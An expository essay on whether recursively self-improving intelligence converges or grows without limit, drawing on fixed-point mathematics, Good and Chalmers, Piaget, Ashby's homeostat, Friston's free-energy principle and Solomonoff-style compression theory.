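# Whether self-improving intelligence converges to a stable state or grows without limit

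## What it means for intelligence to converge

In recursive self-improvement, the improved system carries out, or helps carry out, the next improvement. For example, a program might write a better version of itself, which then writes a better version again. Recursive self-improvement is a kind of self-refinement, which covers any process that takes its own output as input and revises it, whether or not its ability to revise improves. A person redrafting a letter is an example of self-refinement, as is a language model that criticises its own answer and then writes another. Any such process raises the question of whether it settles at a state that is stable and good enough or keeps gaining capability.

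The best-known argument for continued gain comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He declined to guess what principles the later machines would run on, because machines would devise them.

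Good's argument gives a reason to expect one step beyond human designers, but it does not show that later steps will be as large. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as a chain of premises and finds this gap in what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems turn out not to be much better designers.

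In lectures he gave in Illinois in December 1949, John von Neumann had considered whether an automaton can build another more complicated than itself. Living things descend from far simpler ancestors, yet an automaton would seem to need to be more complicated than what it builds, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it must contain a full description of the product and rules for assembling it. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, concluded that there is a critical size below which each automaton builds a simpler one, and above which it can build others as complex as itself or more so. Above that size the process, "if properly arranged", can become explosive. He guessed that the critical number of parts runs into the millions, given a dozen or two kinds of simple part. He admitted that nobody could yet define "complication", by which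 he meant something like the potential to do difficult and involved things.

Size above the threshold permits growth but does not guarantee it, because growth also depends on how the system is arranged. An automaton that builds exact copies of itself forever avoids degeneration without becoming more complex. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its hypothesis is that a system crosses the threshold when it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of the part of itself that it is improving. This paper, too, lacks a single number for complexity, so the threshold is an analogy rather than a measured quantity.

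Intelligence converges, rather than growing without limit, if a mind revises its beliefs and plans until no further revision is worth making and then stops. Some theories take this process of settling to be what intelligence is.

### Fixed points, cycles and divergence

A little mathematics gives both pictures a common form. Let x(n) be the state of a system after n rounds. The state may be a number, a draft, a program or the weights of a neural network. Let T be the improvement operator, the rule that turns the present state into the next one. Then

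x(n+1) = T(x(n)).

A fixed point is a state that T leaves unchanged. It is stable if the process returns to it after a small disturbance. In recursive self-improvement, the state includes the mechanism that makes the revisions, and applying T amounts to running the current system on itself. The same T can therefore accomplish more in the tenth round than in the first.

The Babylonian method for finding the square root of 2 is about the simplest process that converges. Take a guess x, divide 2 by it, and average the two numbers:

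T(x) = (x + 2/x)/2.

If the guess x is too small, then 2/x is too large, and the square root of 2 lies between them. Starting from 1, the method gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. The guess stops changing only when x equals 2/x, or x squared equals 2. This fixed point is stable even against large disturbances. If the guess jumps to 10, the method then gives 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.444 and 1.4145.

Starting from a whole number, the process never reaches the square root of 2 exactly, because every round yields a fraction and the square root of 2 is not a fraction. For most purposes this does not matter. A carpenter who wants the diagonal of a one-metre square to the nearest millimetre has an error of about two and a half millimetres after the second round and about two thousandths of a millimetre after the third. The third guess is sufficient, meaning that it is good enough by a stated standard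 and further improvement is not worth the effort. The carpenter sets that standard, and repeating T would keep refining the guess forever.

Other rules with the same fixed point behave differently. Repeatedly applying T(x) = 2/x from a start at 1 gives 2, then 1, then 2 again, in an endless cycle. Applying T(x) = x³/2 from a start at 1.5 gives 1.69, 2.40, 6.94 and 167, and the values continue to grow without limit. This growth is the kind of divergence that matters here, although in general any process that fails to approach a limit diverges, including the cycle. The same rule started at 1.4 gives 1.37, 1.29, 1.08, 0.62 and 0.12, and approaches zero. Whether a self-improving system converges to a fixed point therefore depends on whether that point is stable and where the process starts, as well as on whether the point exists.

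The cubic rule happens to have a threshold like von Neumann's. The square root of 2 corresponds to his critical size, with degeneration below it and explosion above it. The rule also has a stable fixed point at zero, where nothing of value is left.

### Why shrinking gains do not settle the matter

A process whose gains keep shrinking can still grow without limit, though people often assume it must level off. If successive rounds add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each gain covers half of the remaining distance to 1, so the total approaches 1 and never exceeds it. If the rounds instead add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the gains also shrink towards zero, but the total eventually passes any limit. This is because 1/3 and 1/4 together add more than 1/2, as do the next four gains, the eight after that, and so on, with each group twice as long as the last. The growth is slow, and the total takes more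 than thirty thousand rounds to pass 10.

The same thing happens with percentages. As an example of diminishing returns, Chalmers imagines gains in intelligence of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, each half the one before. Compounded forever, these gains raise the system's intelligence by a little over 21%. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on, where the nth gain is 10% divided by n, the system eventually passes any given level, although doubling its starting level takes more than six hundred generations. The two sequences are identical for the first two generations. An observer who has only a record of shrinking gains therefore cannot tell which kind of process produced it. A reason to believe in a particular law of returns would help.

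The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on recursive self-improvement cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, for the view that the process should "either flatline or blow up", because a gradual rise would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Robin Hanson, an economist, instead expects improvements to accumulate slowly. If progress is measured per round of self-improvement, more patterns of diminishing returns seem to allow a gradual rise than Yudkowsky suggests, since gains that shrink like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, or more slowly, add up without limit. But Yudkowsky is referring to calendar time, and slow growth per round can still be fast growth per year if the rounds get short enough. Growth equations describe how the pace of improvement depends on the level already reached.

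Intelligence can also converge at a very high level. If the first gain is 100% rather than 10%, and each later gain is half the one before, the process levels off at almost five times its starting level. Chalmers concedes that physics rules out growth to infinity, but notes that his argument needs only finitely many steps, say a hundred, provided they add up to superintelligence. So one can accept that every self-improving system must level off somewhere and still accept most of what Good feared or hoped for. The remaining dispute is whether it levels off near the human level or far beyond it.

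### An answer, a design, a level of capability

So far x has been a number, and "converges" has had one meaning. In an intelligent system, at least three things may converge, and people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

An answer converges when further revision changes it negligibly or not at all. The Babylonian method, for example, revises an estimate of a square root until the estimate settles. An answer can converge whether or not the system producing it improves. A calculator gets no better at finding square roots by running the method, and a model whose essay has stopped changing may or may not be able to write a better one later.

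A design converges when the system, applied to itself, produces the same system. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If it is run on its own source code, it may become perhaps 20% faster the first time and a further 3% the second, and after a few more rounds it reaches a fixed point of zero improvement. (The percentages are illustrative, not measurements.) The gains run out because each round makes the compiler faster but need not add a new kind of optimisation.

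Yampolskiy also makes a much stronger claim than that each self-improving system will settle into a stable state. He argues that all such systems aiming at superintelligence will end up with the same architecture. If intelligence has an upper limit, he reasons, different systems will reach it by different routes and then trim their code for speed, until each has found the smallest program with that level of ability. He heads the passage "RSI Convergence Theorem", but it contains a thought experiment rather than a proof. He notes that the argument could fail if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs share the top level, or if the systems have specialised in different environments.

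Capability converges when performance stops rising. In checkers, for example, a program can work out the best move in every position, after which, as Yampolskiy points out, its play cannot improve. Its design can still change, since programmers could keep rewriting the code without affecting how well it plays. Certain computer viruses similarly rewrite their own code each time they spread, to escape detection, while the underlying algorithm stays the same. Performance can also change while the design stays fixed, because a program will usually perform better with more memory or a faster processor.

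Whether a level of capability converges also depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that never falls and cannot exceed 100 must converge, whatever the underlying system does. If a positive quantity A doubles every round but is reported as A/(1 + A), the reported figure levels off near 1 while A grows without limit. Chalmers notes that the same applies to intelligence. If his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asks only that the measure match intuitive judgments about intelligence reasonably well. That seems fair, but because results depend on the scale, a flat curve on a test is weak evidence of a flat capability until one knows how far the scores were from the test's maximum.

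None of these kinds of convergence is good in itself. A system that accepts only changes that help immediately can get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Worse, when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones, the data can lose variety, an effect called model collapse. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as convergence toward a degenerate fixed point. The process settles on a poor result, much as the cubic rule settles on zero.

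### Fixed and changing evaluators

Judging whether one version is better than another requires an evaluator, which is whatever determines the better one. It can be a proof checker, a test suite, the rules of a game, another model or a person. For example, a guess at the square root of 2 can be evaluated by squaring it and measuring how far the result is from 2.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and bases its main division on the evaluator. Bounded self-refinement, which the survey calls "convergent and evaluable", improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, which it calls "divergent in principle", changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with nothing fixed outside the system to constrain it.

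This division is useful, but the definitions don't guarantee what the labels imply. A fixed evaluator alone does not ensure convergence. The rule 2/x cycles forever even though its target is fixed, and a system that earns a point for every new prime number it finds can keep earning points as long as its hardware lasts. Guaranteeing that the score converges also requires a ceiling on the score and a rule that rejects any change that lowers it. Even then, the design may keep changing between versions with the same score.

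A changing evaluator does not have to bring growth either. A system that can rewrite its own marking scheme could arrive at one that gives full marks to whatever it already does. Neither the system nor the scheme would then change further, so the pair would have reached a fixed point, but a worthless one. The criteria may also drift from round to round, so that the process never settles and never gets better at anything in particular. "Divergent" in the survey's sense covers this kind of drift as well as an explosion. Yampolskiy builds a similar assumption into his terms when he describes truly recursive self-improvement as theoretically free of diminishing returns. But it is disputed whether a system that improves its own ability to improve will run into diminishing returns, and this can't be settled by definition.

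When the evaluator changes, a system's scores can no longer show whether it has improved. A rise from 70 to 80 is a gain if the test stayed the same, but if the system rewrote the test in between, the two scores aren't comparable. Only a separate measure that the system has not changed can then show whether anything improved.

Most of the evidence concerns bounded self-refinement, the easier case. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the papers they collected study it, typically with an automatic signal guiding the changes and people auditing the results. Their collection is a sample of the literature, and one annotator checked the classification. About three quarters of the papers date from 2026, so few have had time to be replicated or criticized. The collection also omits any research that AI companies chose not to publish, and Chen and colleagues expect the most advanced work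 to be at those companies.

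## Theories that define intelligence as reaching equilibrium

Several theories in psychology, neuroscience and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) treat intelligence as a way of regaining balance. When something upsets the fit between a creature and its surroundings, the creature changes until the fit returns. Settling in this way within one environment doesn't imply that capability converges, which would mean that the system's ability to cope with new environments rises and then levels off. A thermostat, for example, brings a cold room back to 20 degrees and holds it there without getting better at controlling temperature, and it would be useless with a heater that worked in reverse.

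### Piaget's widening balances

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children come to reason, treated thought as a continuation of biological adaptation. In *The Psychology of Intelligence*, he argued that people act only when they feel a need, meaning that something has upset the equilibrium between organism and environment, and that action tends to restore this equilibrium. He regarded thought as internalised action, so his account covers thinking as well as movement.

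In Piaget's theory, schemes are the repeatable patterns in what a child does and thinks. Assimilation fits new information into an existing scheme, while accommodation changes the scheme to suit the information. A baby who can grasp a rattle assimilates a wooden block by grasping it the same way, and accommodates when a large ball forces her to use both hands. Piaget, as quoted in a Temple University presentation, defined intelligence as the state of equilibrium towards which these successive adaptations tend. If one round of assimilation and accommodation is the improvement operator, intelligence is its fixed point.

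Piaget called formal logic "the axiomatics of states of equilibrium of thought", roughly a formal description of thinking that no longer needs correction. For example, someone who has mastered addition and subtraction can undo any step, such as by taking 3 away after adding it, and no new sum will force her to revise her arithmetic. Convergence is plausible here because the structure already covers every case of its kind. But she can also use her arithmetic to learn algebra, so reaching equilibrium in one domain can lead to further growth in another.

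Piaget later developed this side of the theory in a section of *L’Équilibration des structures cognitives* (1975) on *équilibration majorante*, or augmenting equilibration. When a child's scheme fails, she builds a structure that handles the problem case along with the old ones, rather than returning to the old balance as a thermostat would. Each new balance therefore covers more cases than the last.

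In Piaget's theory, the sequence has something like an end in a child's development but none in science. He described reasoning from pure hypotheses as the "final differentiation" of thought, and he regarded the adult level as an equilibrium, though only a relative one. According to the Whitehead Research Project's *Jean Piaget (1896–1980)*, he held that no science is ever complete, so scientific knowledge grows in an open spiral.

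Piaget defines intelligence as an equilibrium, but his theory leaves open whether capability levels off. He describes a sequence of wider and wider equilibria without measuring how much wider each one is than the last. Even if the sequence never ends, capability may or may not approach a limit.

### The homeostat and the first setting that works

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) asks how a nervous system made of machine-like parts can come to behave adaptively. He wanted a mechanism definite enough to build. His standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or stalk it, but eventually it learns to sit where it is warm and unhurt. For Ashby, behaviour is adapted when it keeps essential variables, such as body temperature, within the limits that survival requires.

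W. Ross Ashby proposed that the nervous system is "ultrastable". Its variables affect one another through feedback, and the settings of the connections between them determine whether disturbances die away or grow. If a disturbance grows until a variable crosses a critical limit, the settings jump to new values, which may or may not be better. The jumps continue until the variables stay within their limits.

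To test this reasoning, Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre. A rotary switch on each unit determines how the incoming currents act on the magnet. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together have 25⁴ (390,625) combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps from position to position until the magnet comes back.

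In a demonstration with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre instead of towards it. The magnet ran past the limit, the switch moved to a new setting, and that setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. By contrast, Ashby points out, an ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round would keep increasing the aircraft's roll to the very end.

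This stopping rule finds a sufficient setting rather than the best one, because the relay responds only to whether a magnet has passed the limit. A setting that barely holds the magnet and one that returns it promptly to the centre both leave the relay open, so both end the search. Suppose that one setting in ten is stable and each trial takes a second. A random search would then end after ten seconds on average. Trying all 390,625 settings to find the best would take four and a half days, and the machine has no way of comparing them. The economist Herbert Simon called taking the first option that is good enough "satisficing". The search can also discard a good setting. In one of Ashby's worked examples, a setting has a stable resting state, but the system happens to be at a point from which it runs out of bounds, so the setting changes again.

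Ashby argued that living things use the same process. He quoted the biologist Jennings's description of how *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, responds to a cloud of carmine grains. It bends to one side, then briefly reverses the water current that carries the grains, then contracts into its tube. If the grains keep coming, it eventually breaks loose and swims off to build a tube elsewhere. *Stentor* stops at the first response that brings relief, even if a later one would have been better.

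In all these cases, the system converges to regulation in its current environment. Ashby showed this by joining two of the homeostat's magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The system became unstable and then found a setting that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again. The homeostat's capability stayed constant after Ashby built it, because nothing it did added to its stock of settings and it kept no record that would shorten the next search.

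He claimed more for the brain. In the preface he writes that a nervous system's adaptation tends to improve as it has more encounters with its environment, and he calls the principle's power to develop adaptation "unlimited". This is compatible with the stopping rule, because each search can end at the first adequate response while the collection of adequate responses keeps growing. How far the collection can grow depends on how many different situations the animal meets and how many responses it can retain, neither of which the stopping rule determines.

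### Free energy and the dark room

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has extended the idea of regulation to perception, learning and evolution. According to his free-energy principle, living things persist by avoiding surprise. The surprise of a sensation s is −ln p(s|m), where m is the organism's model of the world, so a sensation is more surprising the less probable it is under the model. "Model" is used broadly to include the organism's body as well as its beliefs.

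An organism usually cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up every possible cause of the sensation. It can instead reduce a quantity called free energy, F. *Brain activity and cognition*, a paper on thermodynamics and the brain, *Brain activity and cognition*, gives a formula that amounts to

F = −ln p(s|m) + D(q(c) ‖ p(c|s,m)).

Here q(c) is what the organism believes about the causes c of its sensation, and p(c|s,m) is what it ought to believe, given the sensation and its model. D measures the gap between the two. It is zero when they agree and is never negative, so

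F ≥ −ln p(s|m).

Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise, and pushing it down keeps surprise below a known level.

For example, suppose an animal hears a rustle that only wind or a fox could have made. Its model gives wind a prior probability of 90% and a fox 10%, but a fox makes this sound 90% of the time and wind only 10%. The probability of the rustle is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which gives a surprise of 1.71, and the two causes are now equally likely. While the animal still believes that wind is 90% likely, D is 0.37 and F is 2.08. If it revises its belief to 50%, F falls to 1.71 and the belief has converged, whether or not the animal's capability does. F can fall further only if the animal moves, which changes what it senses, or learns, which changes its model.

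If an animal's aim is to avoid surprise, it should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there forever. That would be a stable fixed point with almost no intelligence. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate about this objection between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston replies that the objection rests on confusing H(s), the entropy of the sensations, which measures how much they vary, with H(s|m), their average surprise for an organism with model m. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among twenty daylight scenes. In a dark room the input never varies, so H(s) is zero, but each moment of darkness carries a surprise of 4.6. Outdoors, where the twenty scenes occur equally often, H(s) rises to 3.0 but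 the average surprise falls to 3.0, so the animal minimises surprise by leaving the room. Some animals do live in caves because, according to Friston, evolution has fitted their models to caves.

This reply works only if some expectations resist revision. An animal that could rewrite its whole model might learn to expect darkness, and then nothing in the room would surprise it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) appeals to expectations that natural selection has built in, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. An animal in an empty room will get hungry however well it has learned to predict the dark. These innate expectations define an acceptable state before any search begins, as the 45-degree limit does in the homeostat.

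Thornton objects that with enough freedom in choosing the model, almost any behaviour reduces surprise. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium that differ only in how they assign probabilities. When a pink blob appears, one crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, one does nothing, one wanders off and ends up filming a tartan flag, and one recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that selection will favour whichever robot has the lowest average free energy. He accepts that the principle contains a tautology, as natural selection does, but says it is valuable because it explains how organisms keep surprise low.

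Friston also claims that, under the principle, each environment has a single optimum agent, but no "super-model" fits every environment. Clark doubts that each environment has only one optimum, since a wood contains many species, each adapted in its own way. If Friston is right, a model could converge on the optimum for a fixed environment, but this would not limit capability across environments. A social animal's environment also consists largely of other animals that are revising their own models, so the optimum may keep changing.

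The theory must also explain why animals explore, not just why they leave the dark room. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent planning ahead should minimise expected free energy, which includes a reward for information gain, meaning how far an observation is likely to change the agent's beliefs. Such an agent accepts more surprise now to have less later. If the environment has fixed, learnable rules, though, this reward should shrink as the agent learns them and expects fewer observations to change its beliefs, so curiosity raises capability only while there is something left to learn.

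Seth and colleagues also describe the free-energy principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis. A prediction that capability will level off would therefore have to come from a model of a specific agent. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* (2019) calls the minimisation "without end", because an organism must maintain its boundary for as long as it lives. This does not imply endless improvement, since a thermostat also regulates temperature for as long as it runs without getting better at it.

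### Intelligence with no goal given in advance

Ashby and Friston both begin with a standard of balance, which is a limit on a magnet's swing for Ashby and the expectations of a species for Friston. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), Weaver and Veitas object to starting with such a standard. They mainly criticise Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that a goal already defines a problem, so the definition leaves out the earlier work of forming the problem and of separating the agent from its environment. A value that guides behaviour also limits it, because an agent that has maximised the value has no further reason to explore.

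Weaver and Veitas take their alternative from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who considered individuation, the process by which distinct things form, more basic than the things themselves. They give the example of two people arguing. While the argument lasts, the situation is metastable, meaning that it holds together but contains tensions that could lead to agreement or to a breakdown, and nobody can deduce the outcome beforehand. A homeostat moves towards rest within a fixed set of possibilities, whereas individuation can change the set, for instance by adding variables. On this view, final stability is an idealisation that would require a closed system, and organisms and ecosystems are open.

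In Weaver and Veitas's account, intelligence grows as new levels form. When the individuals at one level are numerous and varied enough, they can become components of more complex individuals at the next, as cells do in organisms and people do in organisations. Weaver and Veitas see "no end, in principle" to this expansion. Their argument supports the possibility of unlimited growth better than its likelihood, because a new level can form only if there is enough variety below it, and they do not show that this variety will always exist or how quickly new levels will form. They add that development can reverse when established structures break up.

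Weaver and Veitas present open-ended intelligence as a complement to goal-directed intelligence, and both ideas can hold, since a system may reach equilibrium on every problem it has while new problems keep forming. But their "intelligence" is closer to coordination than to problem-solving. Their proposed measure combines two things: how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and how many distinct behaviours the whole can show. They are unsure whether individuation can be quantified in general. By this measure, a city that keeps developing new institutions might become steadily more intelligent without getting better at any task someone could set it.

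## Intelligence as compression, and what converges when a learner compresses

Friston's surprise, −ln p(s|m), becomes the number of bits needed to record the sensation s in a code designed for the model m when the logarithm is taken to base 2 instead of e. An animal that gets better at predicting its sensations could therefore also store them in less space. Some theories treat intelligence itself as a form of compression. Unlike the theories of equilibrium, they have a theorem about how much error a learner makes before its predictions converge.

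### Why prediction and compression are the same task

A good code gives short codewords to common events and long ones to rare events. Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and each length equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the event. A report takes 1.75 bits on average, and no unambiguous code does better. When the probabilities are not powers of one half, arithmetic coding can encode the whole sequence of reports as a single number. Its length is within about two bits of −log₂ p, where p is now the probability of the whole sequence.

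Any predictor can therefore be used as a compressor, provided that the reader has the same predictor to decode the message. The reverse also holds, since using a codeword of L bits implicitly assigns the event a probability of 2^−L. Bad predictions make messages longer than necessary, so someone who thought the four kinds of weather equally likely would use 2 bits for every report, a quarter of a bit too many on average. Developers train language models by reducing log loss, the average of −log p for the word or word fragment that comes next, so training shortens the code for the training text.

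### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's mixture

The weather code relies on knowing how often it rains. A learner facing an unknown source doesn't know the probabilities, so it needs a measure of compressibility that doesn't depend on them. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low K, because a few instructions print them. A million coin tosses almost always have a K of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The first million binary digits of π look as irregular as coin tosses, but they have a low K because a short program prints them. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, roughly the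 length of a program that translates between the two machines.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a predictor on this idea. Imagine feeding coin tosses to a universal computer as its program. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, defines Solomonoff's M(x) as the probability that the output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−l(p), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x.

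Here l(p) is the length of p in bits. Every program that fits the data so far contributes, but each extra bit of length halves its weight. Hutter connects the first feature with Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation consistent with the observations, and the second with Occam's razor. The probability that a symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). After 01010101, for instance, much of the weight lies with short programs that go on alternating. (Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses similar weights, for environments instead of programs.)

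Up to a constant factor, M equals a weighted average over sources. A source ν is a rule that gives each possible next symbol a probability, such as a biased coin, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for that rule. The mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(x).

If the true source μ is computable, it is one of the terms in this sum. No term is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as that one term:

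ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) μ(x).

This property is known as dominance. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns it into a statement about code lengths, the step from which *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) derives a bound on the predictor's extra loss:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The mixture needs at most K(μ) more bits than a predictor given the true source from the start, however long the sequence is. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the excess averages at most 0.1 bits per symbol over the first thousand symbols and 0.0001 bits per symbol over the first million.

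### The convergence theorem

The result is easiest to see for a deterministic binary source. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol to which the mixture gives the higher probability. When the guess is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so encoding it takes at least one bit. The true source gives its own sequence a probability of 1 and a code length of zero, so the mixture needs at most K(μ) bits to encode the whole sequence. If K(μ) = 100, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on a deterministic sequence at the order of K(μ).

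With a random source, even a perfect predictor guesses wrong sometimes, so Solomonoff's theorem compares probabilities instead. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 and the true probability, and square it. For binary sequences from a computable source, the expected values of these squares, summed over all time, satisfy

Σ E[(M(0|past) − μ(0|past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

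This form of the bound appears in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Hutter's version adds a constant that does not depend on the length of the sequence. The bound holds because a prediction that is off by d wastes at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average, and at most K(μ) bits can be wasted in total. The squared errors therefore add up to at most K(μ) times ln 2 / 2.

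For K(μ) = 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 34.7. So at most about 3,466 predictions in an endless sequence can have an expected squared error above 0.01, which corresponds to being off by about ten percentage points.

The theorem limits how many bad steps there are, but not when they occur. A source that prints a billion 0s and then only 1s has a short program, because a billion is easy to describe. After so many 0s, a predictor will confidently and wrongly expect another when the switch comes. Someone who does not know K(μ) also cannot work out how many more bad steps the theorem allows.

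Here, the predictions about one source converge, but the predictor need not settle on a single explanation. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that good prediction does not require identifying the true source. The predictor's rule for weighting programs never changes, so its design does not converge, and it learns without improving itself.

The bound also allows a new set of errors for each new source. If a source had a complexity of a billion bits, errors could exceed the same level on 34.7 billion steps, more than most learners would ever observe. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore treats the theorem as a justification for predicting long sequences of low complexity. The bound also leaves out computing time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits, and a machine that tested a trillion of them per second would need about 40 billion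 years to test them all, even if every program finished instantly.

### Why a learner cannot tell that it has finished

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose K exceeds a million bits. The second program, with the first one inside it, might be 100,000 bits long. It would then be a 100,000-bit description of a string that supposedly has no description under a million bits, which is a contradiction. (If the first program is longer than that, replace the million with a larger number.)

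A learner can still approach K from above. It can run all programs in turn, giving each a little more time in every round, and keep the shortest one that has so far printed the data. The length of the program it keeps never increases and eventually reaches K. But some shorter programs will still be running, and no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. The learner therefore reaches a fixed point but cannot tell that it has. Similarly, Hutter explains that a computer can approach Solomonoff's M from below but cannot in general tell how close it has come.

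Hutter proves that no computable predictor dominates all computable sources. The difficulty is that for any computable predictor, we can define a source that always produces the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, yet the source is computable, because it only has to run the predictor and output the opposite of its prediction. Mixing this source into the predictor gives a new predictor that can learn it, but the same method gives another source that the new predictor gets wrong. So predictions about one source can converge, but the range of sources a computable predictor handles can always be extended.

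### Curiosity as compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, used compression to explain why a learner would seek out anything new. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) describes his theory of compression progress as linking curiosity to the discovery of previously unrecognised regularities. The learner keeps a record h of what it has observed, and when it improves its compressor it receives a reward equal to the fall in code length:

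reward = L(old compressor, h) − L(new compressor, h).

The learner gets its reward from data that contain a pattern it can find but has not found yet. Television static gives no reward because no compressor can shorten it. A dark room soon stops giving any because its sensations already compress to almost nothing, much as a person loses interest in a tune once it is completely predictable.

On a fixed record, this kind of interest has to end. If the record starts at a million bits and its shortest description is 200,000 bits, the learner's rewards can total at most 800,000 bits, however many discoveries it makes. But the learner cannot compute the length of the shortest description. A learner given a million binary digits of π, without being told what they are, may go for years without any reward, just as it would with coin tosses, and then find the formula and gain nearly a million bits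 at once. So a long spell without progress may mean either that no pattern remains or that the learner has not found it.

New observations can also restart the process. If they keep containing new regularities, the total reward has no limit. Whether curiosity runs out therefore depends partly on the world, much as it does with Seth and colleagues' reward for information gain.

### A fixed mechanism with unlimited output

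Kolmogorov complexity starts from an output and asks how short a program could produce it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, starts from a system and asks how many outputs it can produce. The paper defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length of the system's full description in bits and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to shorten the description of the other. A system knows a domain if C stays fixed while I grows without limit as the domain gets larger. If C has to grow along with the number of answers, the system has only memorised them.

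Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of the 81 products of single digits takes about 567 bits and has a density of 0.011. About 100 more bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits turn the table into the method taught in school, which works for numbers of any length. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, so the density is about 1 for numbers of that length and about 10 for 1,000-digit numbers. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers does not count as knowing addition in this sense, because 64-bit numbers need a bigger circuit.

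Under this definition, a system whose description never changes can produce new results forever without getting better, just as a calculator can keep finding square roots. Endless output is therefore not evidence of endless gains in capability.

The measure is also a poor guide to how hard a domain is. A program that repeats whatever number it receives has a fixed description and unlimited independent outputs, so it scores as high on repetition as the school method does on multiplication. Choi accepts something similar for addition and multiplication, calling multiplication more complex but not more intelligent. He also considers a graded version of independence, in which the products of 100-digit numbers count as recombinations of about a hundred basic facts. Under that version, the density of every fixed algorithm stays bounded, so it contrasts less sharply with that of a lookup table,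 which still falls towards zero.

Choi classes large language models as systems that know, because a fixed set of weights gives correct answers to an effectively unlimited range of new questions. This classification depends on treating the limit on input length as an engineering constraint rather than a boundary of the model's domain. It also depends on the answers staying correct as the questions get longer, which is an empirical matter. Choi acknowledges that nobody has yet estimated N for a language model at scale.

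### Language models as compressors

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2024) showed that predictive language models can serve as general-purpose compressors. According to *Atomic Units of X*, it also showed that compression performance can help explain how models scale. A later preprint, *Understanding is Compression*, drew a stronger conclusion from such results. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject that conclusion in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, arguing that a gain in compression does not by itself show understanding.

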